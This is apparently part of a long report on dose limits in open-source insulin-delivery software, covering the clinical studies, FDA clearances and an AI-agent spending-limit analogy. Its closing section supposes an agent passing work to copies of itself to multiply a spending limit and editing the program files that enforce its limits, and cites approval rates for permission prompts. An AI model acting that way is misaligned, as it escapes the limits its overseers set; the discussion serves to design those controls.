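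CREATE also can't show whether tighter limits are safer than looser ones, because everyone in the AndroidAPS group had the same app. The trial's registry entry, ANZCTR's *Assessing efficacy and safety of Automated Insulin Delivery utilizing open source technology*, describes that app as "locked-down" but gives no numerical limits. If the trial's app kept the hard limits that the public app probably had at the time, adults could not have set max IOB above 12 units unless they used the insulin-resistant patient type. The 2020 version of the entry adds that if the phone or app failed, the pump would alert the user and return to standard pump therapy.

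Participants had more help than most users of these systems, because they saw the study staff at six or more scheduled visits. They had also already used a pump for at least six months. The main fault during the trial, which no dose limit could have prevented, was that the pump's battery began to run down within hours or days. The researchers delayed further recruitment until they had refurbished pumps.

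### The Loop Observational Study

The Loop Observational Study supervised its participants much less. The Jaeb Center for Health Research ran it with Tidepool, the organisation behind Tidepool Loop. It enrolled 1,127 people, of whom 872 started, 606 of them new to Loop and 266 already using it. They used Loop however they liked and answered a weekly survey about severe lows.

*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) reports on 558 of the new users over six months. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73%. They had 51 severe lows, or 18.7 per 100 person-years, and five of these involved a seizure or loss of consciousness. They had reported a rate of 181 per 100 person-years for the three months before they started Loop.

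Much of this tenfold fall is probably due to the way the researchers counted. Participants reported the earlier events from memory, and nobody checked those reports. During the study, the researchers reviewed each report and counted it only if it met the definition of a severe low. People may also have started Loop because they had just had a bad few months, and a better period tends to follow a bad one anyway. The sensors recorded a much smaller change, with median time below 54 mg/dL going from 0.40% to 0.36%.

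The share of people with at least one severe low is a steadier measure, because a few people with many events can't distort it. That share fell from 18% in the three months before Loop to 5% in the first three months with it. Over three months, it was 6% in the T1D Exchange, a registry of clinic patients, according to the summary of Tidepool's FDA submission reproduced by Innolitics. So Loop users were about as likely to have a severe low as the registry's patients, and they spent more time in range than before.

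The study could also have missed some harm. Lum and colleagues left out 241 of the 799 new users who had enrolled, nearly all because they provided too little data. If any of them gave up Loop after a frightening episode of low blood sugar, the results would not include that episode. The participants also had unusually high incomes. Among those who reported their income, 70% lived in households earning $100,000 or more.

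Some of Loop's current limits can't have contributed to these results because they didn't exist during the study. The ceiling on accumulated insulin, for example, was added later, in version 3.2.0. About 90% of the new users had only an Omnipod, so they had no user-set limit in the pump. At the time, most versions of Loop dosed by changing the basal rate, which protected against repeated commands.

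### The 175 people within the guardrails

Tidepool submitted the study to the FDA to support Tidepool Loop. Because Tidepool Loop's proposed guardrails ruled out some settings that participants had used, Tidepool separately analysed 175 participants who were at least six years old, used only the insulins Humalog or Novolog, and kept their settings within the guardrails at least 90% of the time. Their time in range rose from 62% to 70%, and their rate of severe hypoglycaemia fell from 192.0 to 42.3 events per 100 person-years.

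The guardrails in this analysis were the permitted ranges for the glucose target and the glucose safety limit, not limits on doses. A person could keep both settings within range and still have a maximum bolus far above what they needed or a badly wrong insulin sensitivity factor (ISF).

Ten people reported 64 of the 84 severe lows that the group recalled from the three months before the study. Without those ten, the earlier rate would have been about 48 per 100 person-years, close to the later 42.3. They can't simply be left out, since Loop may have helped them most, but a comparison that depends so heavily on ten people's memories is a poor measure of how much the risk fell. The share of people with any severe low went from 15% in the three months before to 8% in up to six months afterward, which suggests that the risk did fall by at least half. Time below 54 mg/dL did not change.

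The later rate is uncertain too. For 23 events to give a rate of 42.3 per 100 person-years, follow-up must have totalled about 54 person-years, or less than four months per person. If everyone had been followed for the full six months, the total would have been 87.5 person-years and the rate 26 per 100 person-years. The summary from Innolitics does not explain the difference.

Some of the other 697 people were too young or used another insulin, so we can't conclude that all 697 ignored the guardrails. Of Lum and colleagues' new users, 12% were under seven, and about 10% of those who named their insulin used something other than Humalog or Novolog. If the same was true of all 872, age and insulin would rule out roughly a fifth of them.

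The 90% rule could exclude many more, including people who were only slightly outside the guardrails. Someone who set a target of 85 mg/dL, just below the minimum of 87, for three hours each night would be outside the guardrails 12.5% of the time and fail the rule. A very cautious user with a safety limit of 115, above the maximum of 110, would also fail. Missing records may have excluded others, because the researchers relied partly on a monthly settings report that each participant had to export by hand. The summary gives no breakdown, so the number who used riskier targets is unknown.

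Nobody seems to have published a comparison of people inside and outside the guardrails, but a crude one is possible from the totals. All 872 people had 95 severe lows in 483 person-years. The smaller group, those within the guardrails, had 23 in 54 person-years, or 43 per 100 person-years. That leaves 72 in 429 person-years for everyone else, or 17 per 100. On these figures, people within the guardrails had severe lows two and a half times as often as everyone else.

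This doesn't mean that the guardrails caused harm. The people within them were followed for less time, and severe lows were more common early on. Lum and colleagues found 27.3 per 100 person-years in the first three months, compared with 18.7 over all six. A person's target may also reflect their risk. People who rarely have bad lows can choose a low target more safely, while those who fear them may choose a higher one. A diabetes specialist told MDedge that some people use open-source systems because they want lower targets than approved devices allow. The group within the guardrails also began with less time in range (62%) than new users overall (67%) or existing users (78%). All 23 events occurred in just 14 people, so replacing two or three participants could have changed the rate noticeably.

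### Larger groups and commercial systems

The largest group comes from BC Diabetes, the Vancouver clinic. Alqahtani, Khan and colleagues, in *Improved Glycemia and Quality of Life With Open-Source AID*, counted 14 severe lows among 1,442 patients in 1,840 person-years up to April 2025. That is 0.8 per 100 person-years, less than a twentieth of the rate in the Loop study. The clinic's support and the method of counting probably both contributed to the difference. The Loop study asked about severe lows every week, and people are more likely to mention an event when asked.

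None of the clinic's patients died over 1,840 person-years. By the same rule as before, the highest plausible death rate is 3 ÷ 1,840, or about one in 600 people a year. Among the 30,000 people who may use open-source systems worldwide, that would be about 49 deaths a year. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, but it means the clinic's data can't rule out a fault that kills dozens of people a year.

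In comparisons, open-source and commercial systems have produced similar results on average. Hejla and colleagues compared the clinic's 143 young open-source users with 55 users of a Tandem system. Time in range did not differ significantly at any point in 18 months, and one person in each group had a severe low. By the end, only 30 open-source users and 33 Tandem users still had sensor data. Their article also cites a 2025 Canadian study of adults, which found no important difference, and a 2024 study of children, which found only small differences between 26 using open-source systems and 20 using Medtronic's MiniMed 780G.

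Open-source systems compare better with Medtronic's older 670G. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* includes a British study in which 30 open-source users had 78.5% time in range, compared with 68.2% for 38 users of the 670G. The study did not randomly assign patients to a system, and people who build their own may be more determined to control their glucose.

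Randomised trials of commercial systems found improvements in time in range close to CREATE's 14 percentage points. In one trial covered by the review *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, Tandem's Control-IQ added 12.4 points for children aged two to five. These systems have different targets, algorithms and dose limits but produce similar gains. Average time in range is therefore unlikely to show whether a limit is too high or too low, because most limits matter only when something goes wrong.

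A Brazilian survey makes it plainer that good averages are compatible with a component that occasionally sends false readings. Ventura, Messias and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical characteristics, glycemic control & quality of life of patients using Android*, found that 62 AAPS users averaged 78.5% time in range, higher than in CREATE. Their systems included a MiaoMiao, the make of reader involved in the overdose that the FDA reported in 2019.

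### The closest thing to a test of limits

No published study appears to have assigned people to different dose limits while keeping the rest of the system the same. The other randomised trials compare automation with no automation. One tested AndroidAPS in 20 adults for four weeks, and Wilkinson and de Bock (2023) discuss it in *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"*. Another, *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Perioperative* patients, tested the older oref0 algorithm in people having surgery.

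*Full closed loop open-source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes* compared two open-source systems directly, without announcing meals to either. AndroidAPS kept the pigs' glucose in range 58% of the time, and Loop did so 35% of the time. After lunch, the pigs spent 1.4% of the time with low glucose on AndroidAPS and 10% on Loop. AndroidAPS's tighter cap on each dose may have helped, but the two systems also predict glucose differently, so the experiment can't isolate the cap's effect.

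The planned FINESSE trial will come closer because two of its groups will use versions of Loop with different dose shares, but those versions also differ in another feature.

### How large a direct test would have to be

A direct test would give everyone the same app and assign each person at random to one of two settings, such as a max IOB of 4 or 8 units for people like the example person. Suppose the tighter limit halves the rate of severe lows. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs roughly:

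person-years in each group = 47 ÷ severe lows per person-year with the looser limit

At the rate Lum and colleagues found, this is 47 ÷ 0.187, or about 250 person-years in each group. The formula assumes that events are independent, but some people have several. In the group of 175, this clustering made the number of events per person about 1.7 times as variable as the formula assumes, so a trial would need about 1.7 times as many person-years.

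| Rate taken from | Severe lows per 100 person-years | Total person-years by the formula | Total allowing for clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 175 people within the guardrails | 42.3 | 220 | 390 |
| Lum and colleagues | 18.7 | 500 | 880 |
| Alqahtani and colleagues | 0.8 | 12,400 | 21,500 |

A trial that followed 880 people for a year would be expensive but possible. However, a limit on the controller is unlikely to halve all severe lows, because the controller seems to cause few of them. Lum and colleagues attributed only one of their 51 events to Loop. The FDA summary contradicts this, attributing none to Loop among new users and four among existing users. Together, these counts come to about one event per 100 person-years. A trial to detect a halving of these events alone would need over 9,000 person-years, even without clustering. Since 9,000 people are thought to have used Loop in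 early 2020, all of them would have had to take part for a year.

Researchers could learn more from a smaller trial by measuring something that happens often, such as time below 54 mg/dL, which the sensor records every day for every participant. The app could also log each time a limit reduces a dose, along with the dose the controller had calculated and the glucose readings that followed. If max IOB never reduced a dose in a thousand person-years, it can't have improved anyone's results in that time, although it might still be worth keeping in case of a rare fault.

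Simulation is a better way to study the rare faults, because researchers can trigger them on demand without hurting anyone. Engineers have already made a fast simulation of AndroidAPS for testing new versions of the algorithm. A researcher could use a similar tool to feed the same stuck reading of 250 mg/dL to the same simulated patient under a max IOB of 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, and repeat this for thousands of patients in an afternoon. The earlier arithmetic suggests that insulin on board would settle at about 4 units for the example person, so limits of 8 and 16 would make no difference.

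Unlike simulated patients, however, real users who find a limit too tight may enter food they haven't eaten or edit the code. The limit that looked safest in simulation could then leave them worse off than a looser one. Only a trial that lets people change the limit and records when they do could measure this.

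## What regulators did, and what they required of an authorised version

Regulators had to respond to self-built systems without results from any such trial. The US FDA warned patients against unauthorised systems in May 2019, created a legal category for dosing software that December, and cleared a version of Loop under that category in 2023.

### The warning of May 2019

The FDA published its warning on 17 May 2019, after the overdose that followed false sensor readings. It was the agency's first warning about self-built systems, according to Diabetes Voice, the magazine of the International Diabetes Federation. The FDA asked patients to use only devices and components it had reviewed, and to discuss the choice with their doctor. It suggested that people worried about cost or availability also talk to their insurer. It asked patients and clinicians to report any harm to MedWatch, its reporting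 programme.

The FDA was much harsher on companies than on patients. It accused manufacturers of "illegally marketing" unauthorised devices, including glucose monitors that patients might connect to a system of their own. In the same notice, it acknowledged that patients "may choose to create these systems" because of preference or cost, and said it was concerned that they might not fully understand the risks.

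This distinction follows from what the FDA regulates. A company generally needs the agency's authorisation before it can market a device like this, but someone who compiles an app for their own pump isn't marketing anything. The notice did not mention the people in between, such as volunteers who publish dosing code for free, or friends and companies who build the app for someone else. A company that charges for builds looks much more like a seller than a parent does, but the FDA did not distinguish between them. It also did not ask anyone to take code down.

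Courtney Lias, an FDA official, expressed a similar view at a meeting of diabetes educators in San Diego. According to The Hospitalist's *FDA official*, Lias accepted that people were building systems because they felt this was the best way to help themselves, but said the risk rises as the systems spread to "a larger community". That worry is reasonable even if the software stays the same, because the first builders wrote the code or knew those who had, while later ones follow instructions and may not recognise a fault.

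The developers did not dispute the warning, and their joint statement opposed any effort to play down adverse events. The OpenAPS developers, quoted by Mulero, called the notice an opportunity to recommit to "radical transparency". Renza Scibilia, a diabetes advocate, objected that "ALL diabetes is DIY", because people with the disease already manage it themselves around the clock. She has a point, since a syringe has no dose limit either, but someone who injects insulin is awake and chooses the dose, while a controller can keep dosing a sleeping person for hours.

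JDRF, a charity that funds research on type 1 diabetes, took a middle position. In *JDRF Statement on FDA Safety Warning for DIY Systems*, Kowalski called the warning "not unexpected" and wanted each person to weigh the risks and benefits. JDRF's priority was to get versions of the self-built systems through FDA review. Nearly two years earlier, it had begun funding work on open protocols, which let devices from different manufacturers communicate.

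### The recall of older Medtronic pumps

On 27 June 2019, six weeks after the warning, Medtronic recalled the pumps that the first self-built systems had depended on. FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) lists the MiniMed 508 and several models in the Paradigm series. Someone nearby could connect to one of these pumps wirelessly, change its settings and control its insulin delivery.

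About 4,000 patients in the United States may have had an affected pump, according to ACP's *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019). Medtronic couldn't update the software in these pumps, so the FDA advised patients to switch to a newer model, and the company offered replacements. The FDA's recall record lists the device's design as the cause of the problem. It also shows that Medtronic wrote to customers again in January 2023, so some people were probably still wearing the pumps.

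Self-built systems relied on the same weakness, which let these pumps accept commands from an OpenAPS rig or from a stranger. OpenAPS used the pump's own maximum basal rate as a backstop. This limit still protected against a bug in the controller, but not against an attacker who could use the weakness to change the pump's settings.

A replacement pump was more secure but often couldn't be used in a self-built system. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* explains that manufacturers typically protect their pumps from being accessed by other companies' devices. In many countries only a few compatible models were available, and many of those were out of warranty. The recall mattered less to new Loop users, since about 90% of those in the Loop Observational Study had only an Omnipod.

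### A device class for controllers

Before 2019, US rules gave a company no simple way to sell dosing software separately from a pump. The FDA automatically puts any new type of device in class III, its strictest category, until it decides otherwise. On 15 July 2019 the pump maker Tandem asked the FDA to place its dosing software, Control-IQ, in class II. The FDA agreed on 13 December and later published the rule in *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). Any company with similar software could then use a simpler route called a 510(k), in which it shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

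The controller class was the last of three device classes. Tidepool describes the other two as covering sensors accurate enough for insulin dosing and pumps designed to work safely with more than one controller. Muoio reported for MobiHealthNews that the FDA had cleared the first such pump, Tandem's t:slim X2, in February 2019. With all three classes in place, a company could in principle sell an app that worked with another company's pump and a third company's sensor.

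In return, the manufacturer of a controller has to meet conditions that the FDA calls special controls. They include these:

- The controller takes glucose readings only from a cleared sensor and sends commands only to a cleared pump, unless the FDA accepts another type.
- It pairs securely with both devices, and keeps working safely if data arrive outside the specified bounds or the connection fails.
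- It stores a record of its commands, the pump's confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections.
- The manufacturer traces every hazard it has identified to a safeguard, and tests each safeguard in the finished product.
- It provides clinical data, trains users and shows that they can operate the product safely.
- It collects data after launch to look for rare harms, if the FDA considers this necessary.

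The FDA's rule leaves the manufacturer to choose and justify its own limits, because no single maximum for dose, rate or insulin on board would suit everyone.

Two of the conditions address the 2019 overdose more directly than a dose limit could. A controller that accepted only cleared sensors would have rejected readings from the patient's unauthorised reader. If the overdose had happened anyway, the stored commands would have shown how much insulin the controller ordered and over what time. The published accounts leave out these details. The underlying problem remains, because a cleared sensor can also fail and send false readings that look normal.

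### What Tidepool changed in Loop

Tidepool first met the FDA about Loop in May 2018, according to Tidepool's index of its regulatory documents, which it published along with minutes of the meetings. In January 2019, half a year before Tandem's request, it proposed its own definition and special controls for a controller class. For a meeting that June, DiSimone (2019), in *Tidepool Loop v1.0*, listed the planned changes to the volunteers' app. These are the ones that affect dosing:

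| Change | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Add minimum and maximum values, and some warnings, to the dosing settings | Keep settings medically appropriate |
| Require all these settings before the app pairs with a pump | None given |
| Remove an insulin model that let users enter a short duration of action, such as 2 hours | Such durations "are not real" |
| Remove the model for Fiasp, a faster insulin | Not then approved for use in pumps |
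| Ignore carbohydrate entries from other apps | Prevent accidental doses |
| Keep retrospective correction on permanently | Most users probably had it on already |
| Let users cancel a bolus with one tap | Often requested, and safer |

Retrospective correction adjusts Loop's forecast when recent glucose has differed from what the app predicted.

Removing the short insulin durations probably improved safety as much as some of the new limits did. In Loop's current six-hour model, about 45% of a dose has yet to act after two hours. Suppose the example person has set the app's insulin duration to two hours and takes 4 units. Two hours later, the app counts no insulin on board, although 1.8 units remain, enough to lower glucose by another 90 mg/dL. Any limit on insulin on board would also be too loose, because the app would leave those 1.8 units out of the total.

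The volunteers' documentation at the time described nine common edits to Loop's code. Tidepool did not let users make any of these edits, but it built two of the changes into its app for everyone. One concerned the Apple Watch, which by default filled in only 75% of a recommended bolus, while the phone filled in the full amount. Tidepool set both to 100%.

The other edit corrected a poor default. Loop users can log fast sugar with a lollipop icon, and the app's default absorption time for this sugar was two hours. Sugar taken for a low absorbs in closer to 30 minutes. If the example person treats a low with 15 grams and the app models absorption as steady over two hours, then half an hour later it still counts about 11 grams as unabsorbed. At their carb ratio of 10, it calculates 1.1 units of insulin to cover sugar that their body has already absorbed. That insulin could cause a second low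 by bringing their glucose about 55 mg/dL below where it would otherwise have been. Users who changed the default made their systems safer, and Tidepool learned from them because the edit was common enough for the volunteers to document.

Some of the changes also reached people who build Loop themselves. From version 3, the volunteers' app has the same permitted ranges for the glucose target and the glucose safety limit as the version the FDA cleared, but people who build the app can still edit those ranges.

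### The clearance of January 2023

The FDA received Tidepool's submission on 17 December 2020 and cleared it 767 days later, on 23 January 2023, according to the 510k Database's *K203689 Tidepool Loop*. The clearance came four years and eight months after the FDA and Tidepool first met about Loop.

The clearance letter and summary, reproduced by Innolitics, show a more restricted product than the open-source app. It is available only on prescription, for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes. A health professional sets the initial maximum basal rate, maximum bolus and the other dosing settings. The summary gives the permitted ranges for glucose targets but no numerical ceiling for either maximum.

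Tidepool Loop also has no automatic boluses. It can raise, lower or stop the basal rate by itself, but the user has to confirm any correction bolus it recommends. Control-IQ, the product Tidepool compared it to, gives correction boluses automatically, so the FDA had already accepted them in principle. By leaving them out, Tidepool kept the protection that the OpenAPS developers had built into oref0, where repeating a command does not repeat a dose.

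The clinical evidence came from the observational study of Loop, including the 175 people whose settings were mostly within the guardrails. Tidepool added extensive testing that didn't involve patients. It ran more than 2,900 automated tests on every build of the app, including tests of its safeguards. It wrote a simulated sensor that could produce faulty data and a simulated pump whose battery, reservoir and errors testers could control. It also watched 51 people use the app in a simulated setting.

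Someone who edits a limit in an open-source app loses the benefit of such testing. The project's tests apply to the original code, and nobody has to run them again on the edited copy before it controls a pump.

### Cleared without a pump

The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop without naming a pump that the software could control. Tidepool and the agency instead agreed in advance on how to add one. Tidepool had written the code for each pump or sensor as a separate plug-in, so it could test the controller with simulators first and then test each real device against a specific plan. Two written procedures set out the criteria for software, security, usability, labelling and training.

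Tidepool could add any pump that met the criteria without another submission, but it would have to return to the FDA if a change departed from the procedures and could significantly affect safety. It could not distribute the app until at least one pump met the criteria. In a document prepared for the agency, Tidepool also promised a new analysis of possible user errors before each new feature or device.

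Finding a pump was harder than agreeing on the procedures. Medtronic and Tidepool gave up their joint project in 2023, according to one edition of DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop*. Insulet was putting all its available resources into its own Omnipod 5 system. The device classes allowed companies to combine their products but did not require them to. Tidepool Loop was still not on sale when the FDA cleared the next version of the software in March 2024.

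### DEKA Loop and twiist

That next version came from DEKA Research and Development, which moved Tidepool's controller from the phone into its own pump. DEKA rewrote the software in another programming language and had to show that the new code gave the same doses. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how DEKA showed this.

DEKA first compared the two programs piece by piece. It then gave both the same 25 sets of inputs and compared their recommendations and intermediate results. It also connected each to a simulated body for 15 scenarios of 24 hours, which included meals, exercise, lost signals and a sensor that read too high or too low. Finally, it generated about a million random days, or about 2,700 years of simulated use, which is more than the 1,840 person-years in the largest study of real open-source users.

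The programs gave equivalent results on 99.76% of those random days. DEKA's staff reviewed the remaining 0.24%, about 2,400 days, one by one. They traced the differences to tiny rounding errors that occasionally pushed a number across a hard threshold. For example, if the safety limit is 75 mg/dL, the controller allows insulin at a predicted low of 75.0001 and stops it at 74.9999. Neither result is wrong, but a developer who copies a controller with hard thresholds should expect some such differences.

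The tests are strong evidence that DEKA copied the controller correctly. They can't show that the original was safe, because both versions would share any flaw in its design. The FDA recognised this. It had planned to order a study of Tidepool Loop after launch, because it was uncertain how the system would perform in a broader population than the one studied. Tidepool Loop had not launched, so that study had not been done. The FDA required the same study for DEKA Loop because it relied on the same clinical data.

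DEKA Loop works only with pumps and sensors that the company has validated. Users get about three hours of in-person training from a health professional, who has had five hours of training from the manufacturer. AAPS spreads its learning stages over at least 76 days, but its users have to choose their own settings and prepare for automatic boluses, which DEKA Loop users don't have to do.

Sequel Med Tech now sells the system as twiist. Tidepool describes twiist Loop as a licensed version of its own product. In October 2026 the FDA also cleared twiist for adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that 307 such adults used it for 13 weeks and their time in range rose from 57% to 73%, with no severe hypoglycaemia. That is about 77 person-years, so by the rule of three, a rate of up to 4 severe episodes per 100 person-years remains plausible.

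Clinicians have already begun to raise the maximum basal rate in twiist. Bellini and a colleague report that this lets the system correct high glucose quickly, even in people who rarely give a bolus. If the example person needs 2 extra units while asleep, a maximum of 4 U/h delivers them in about 35 minutes, and a maximum of 8 U/h in about 16. The higher limit would also let insulin build up faster after a false reading. This trade-off remains in the authorised system, but a clinician now takes part in the decision.

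### Changing a cleared controller

A manufacturer that wants to change a cleared product can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes the company expects to make and how it will test them. Neither Tidepool Loop nor DEKA Loop had one, according to the 510k Database and its separate entry *K234055 DEKA Loop*, although Tidepool's procedures for new pumps and sensors served a similar purpose.

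A later product, DBLG2, did have a formal plan. The FDA cleared this Android app from the French company Diabeloop in December 2025. Diabeloop had named Tidepool Loop as the existing product to which the app was equivalent. According to the clearance letter in FDA (2025), Diabeloop can make changes consistent with the plan without notifying the agency again, but it has to submit a new application if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety.

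| Product | Cleared | Days under review | Where the controller runs | Formal change plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidepool Loop | January 2023 | 767 | iPhone | no |
| DEKA Loop | March 2024 | 82 | the pump | no |
| DBLG2 | December 2025 | 249 | Android phone | yes |

DBLG2 also has a self-learning module, which uses a person's glucose and insulin history to adjust how the controller handles meals, correction boluses and the basal rate. According to Diabeloop's public summary, this is one of several differences from Tidepool Loop that add no "new or modified risks". The company's evidence came from six trials and covered nearly 17,000 patient-weeks, or about 325 person-years.

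But the summary does not state how far or how fast the module may move a setting, whether it measures the change from a value that only the user or clinician can alter, or what the change plan allows. The FDA's reviewers may well have seen these details, but outsiders can't check them as they can the Autosens bounds, which are public in the AAPS code.

The FDA still uses the controller class for new products. In February 2026 it cleared Medtronic software that predicts low glucose, according to the clearance letter on Innolitics.

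### Britain, the EU and Canada

Outside the United States, much of the discussion has been about who is responsible when a self-built system causes harm. Oliver, Reddy and colleagues (2019), a group that included staff of Roche Diabetes Care and the sensor maker Dexcom, wrote that the legal and risk frameworks for clinicians, manufacturers and regulators were undefined. *Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine* notes that some professional bodies advised clinicians not to recommend the systems.

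In Britain, the position was no clearer two years later. In *#WeAreNotWaiting DIY artificial pancreas systems and challenges for the law*, the legal scholars Dickson, Bell and colleagues (2021) found it uncertain whether, and to what extent, clinicians, users, or parents who build a system for a child might be liable. They wrote that general legal principles apply until a court hears a case or an official body issues clearer guidance. A change to the source code would make such a case harder still. If a child received an overdose after a parent raised a limit that volunteers wrote, on a pump whose manufacturer never intended it to take commands from the app, a court would have to decide whether the parent, the volunteers or the manufacturer caused it.

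US clearance doesn't allow a company to sell a product in the EU, which has its own approval system. *A European regulatory pathway for Tidepool loop* (Downey, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2023) discusses how the app might reach European users. Diabeloop, a French company, sought to enter the American market.

Canadian clinicians have gone furthest in giving practical help. Diabetes Canada holds that clinicians should support whichever method of insulin delivery a person chooses. *Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery* (Chambers, Mackay and colleagues, 2023), its guide for professionals, tells them to discuss self-built systems alongside commercial ones.

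The guide pays particular attention to dose limits. Manufacturers fix many of these in commercial systems, but users of open-source systems set their own, so clinicians should check them. The guide advises against setting the maximum bolus above a typical large meal bolus. It also warns that setting the low-glucose cut-off high prevents lows but can leave someone without insulin for too long. This advice addresses a problem that the FDA's warning could not, because people who have decided to build a system still benefit from having someone check their limits.

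Even with a national organisation's support, some questions of liability remain. *Balancing continuity of care and liability concerns* (Elezzabi, 2025) describes a Canadian pharmacy that had to weigh its legal exposure against continuing to care for a customer who used a self-built system.

The international consensus statement by Braune and colleagues, published online in November 2021, agreed with the Canadian approach and called on health professionals and policymakers to support people who use open-source systems. One of those involved told Healio (*Consensus group*, 2021) that a lack of guidance had led to "uncertainty and indecision", and pointed out that many clinicians routinely prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. The comparison is only partly fair, because a doctor who prescribes a drug off-label knows what is in it but may not know which limits remain in a controller that a patient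 has edited.

### User choice and authorised devices

The time it took to authorise a version of Loop is a strong argument for letting people build their own. Someone who decided in May 2018 to wait for the authorised version would still have had nothing to buy almost six years later. Meanwhile, people using the open-source app were spending more time in range.

Authorised products also exclude people whose needs the evidence doesn't cover. Tidepool Loop is not for children under six, although 12% of the new users in Lum and colleagues' study were under seven. DEKA Loop is not for pregnant women or people on dialysis, and its instructions rule out several other diabetes drugs because nobody had tested the combination. AAPS has a setting for pregnancy, with much higher limits. The FDA has good reason not to clear untested uses, but insulin needs change quickly in pregnancy, and a pregnant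 woman who can't get an authorised system still has to dose herself every day.

The case for authorised devices is strongest for people who can't judge the code or the limits themselves, which is most people with diabetes. They don't have to compile any code, and they get a product that someone else has tested, a pump that strangers can't command, and a clinician who helps choose the settings. If something goes wrong, the manufacturer has a legal duty to investigate, and the controller has kept a record. The manufacturer can also force users to update a faulty app, as Insulet did after the decimal-point error.

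Authorisation protects other people too. A parent who edits a limit accepts the risk on behalf of a child, who may be too young to have a view. With a cleared product, the parent can still choose a bad setting but can't remove the app's upper limits.

Open-source and authorised systems can also share safeguards. The volunteers adopted guardrails from the authorised version, and Tidepool adopted two of the users' edits. An open-source app could also keep the same record of commands that the FDA requires, and note every limit that differs from the published code. Users could still change the limits, and after an overdose the developers could find out which ones had been in force.

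## Setting limits for AI agents by the same steps

Anyone who sets limits for an AI agent can start, as the insulin developers did, by asking what the worst malfunction would do. In an invented example, a small laboratory uses an AI agent to buy its supplies. The agent reads the stock records, compares prices on suppliers' websites and pays with a company card, including at night. The laboratory normally spends about $200 a day, and its manager looks through the purchases every day or two.

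### Three limits on spending

As with OpenAPS, the malfunction to plan for is a repeated command. Suppose a supplier's website takes an order for gloves but never confirms it. The agent concludes that the order failed and keeps placing it again until morning. Because shops sell by the box, each repeat buys more gloves, much as another bolus delivers more insulin. An order to bring the stock up to ten boxes would be harmless to repeat, like a temporary basal rate.

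The manager sets three limits:

- $200 for each payment
- three payments an hour
- $1,000 in payments that nobody has reviewed yet

The first two correspond to caps on the size and frequency of a dose. If the manager discovers the fault ten hours after it starts, these two alone allow:

$200 × 3 payments an hour × 10 hours = $6,000

The limit on unreviewed payments works like max IOB. It stops the agent after five payments of $200, which the agent makes in less than two hours, so the loss stays at $1,000 no matter how late the manager arrives.

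This limit is stricter than max IOB in one respect. The unreviewed total falls only when a person reviews a payment, whereas insulin on board falls by itself as the insulin wears off, which lets a faulty controller keep adding more. If payments instead dropped out of the count after two hours, the agent could make five payments every two hours and spend $5,000 in ten hours, almost as much as without the limit. A manager who clears the list each morning without reading it also weakens the limit, because the agent can then spend another $1,000 every day.

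The limit also has to allow normal work. At $200 a day, a $1,000 limit lasts five days, so the agent can keep the laboratory supplied over a long weekend. A $200 limit would reduce the possible loss but might leave the staff without gloves on Monday.

When a payment exceeds a limit, the software should refuse it and tell the manager. Reducing the payment to the limit, as AAPS does with an automatic dose, wouldn't work because a shop won't send a $230 filter for $200. The limit must also apply to the combined spending of everything that can spend from the account. If the agent passes work to ten copies of itself, each with its own $1,000 limit, together they can lose $10,000. OpenAPS had a small version of this problem when two rigs dosed through one pump.

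These three limits don't stop the agent from buying things the laboratory doesn't need. The agent could pay a fake invoice for $180, or place an order based on a wrong stock record, without exceeding any of them. To catch the wrong record, someone has to count the boxes on the shelf, much as a person with diabetes checks a glucose sensor with a fingertip test.

### A limit that rises with spending

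The manager might prefer a relative limit, which would adjust as the laboratory grows:

limit on unreviewed payments = 5 × average daily spending over the last ten days

At $200 a day, this again gives $1,000. But the average depends on the agent's own purchases. Suppose a fault makes the agent spend up to the limit every day, and the manager approves the list each evening after a quick glance.

| Day | Limit | Ten-day average after the agent spends it all |
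|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $280 |
| 2 | $1,400 | $400 |
| 3 | $2,000 | $580 |
| 4 | $2,900 | $850 |
| 5 | $4,250 | $1,255 |

The agent spends $11,550 in five days, compared with $5,000 under a fixed limit, and may spend another $6,275 on the sixth day. The cap on frequency doesn't prevent this, since it allows three $200 payments an hour, or $14,400 a day.

A manager would probably notice a fivefold jump in spending on the first day. A slow rise is easier to miss, and it can happen without a fault. The agent might buy larger packs because they cost less per item. If spending grew by 5% a week, the limit would double in about 14 weeks. Insulin software has the same flaw when a component that raises the basal rate by 20% at a time also raises the dose caps. As with insulin software, the remedy is to calculate the agent's limit from a figure that only the manager can change.

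### Where to put the limit

The manager could write the $1,000 limit into the agent's instructions, but then it works only if the model follows them. A limit in the program that runs the agent works whatever the model outputs, unless the agent can edit that program's files, as agents that write software often can.

The limit is safest outside the agent's reach, as the pump's maximum is for an insulin controller. The laboratory could give the agent a prepaid card with $1,000 on it. After reviewing a set of payments, the manager could top up the card by only their total. The card company doesn't need to know anything about the agent, and no mistake in the agent's software can raise the balance.

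### How people use permission prompts

Many agents rely on a different safeguard, asking permission before each risky action. Until August 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%, about the rate at which hospital staff override soft limits on infusion pumps.

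A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, though perhaps often because they want the work done differently rather than because they see a danger.

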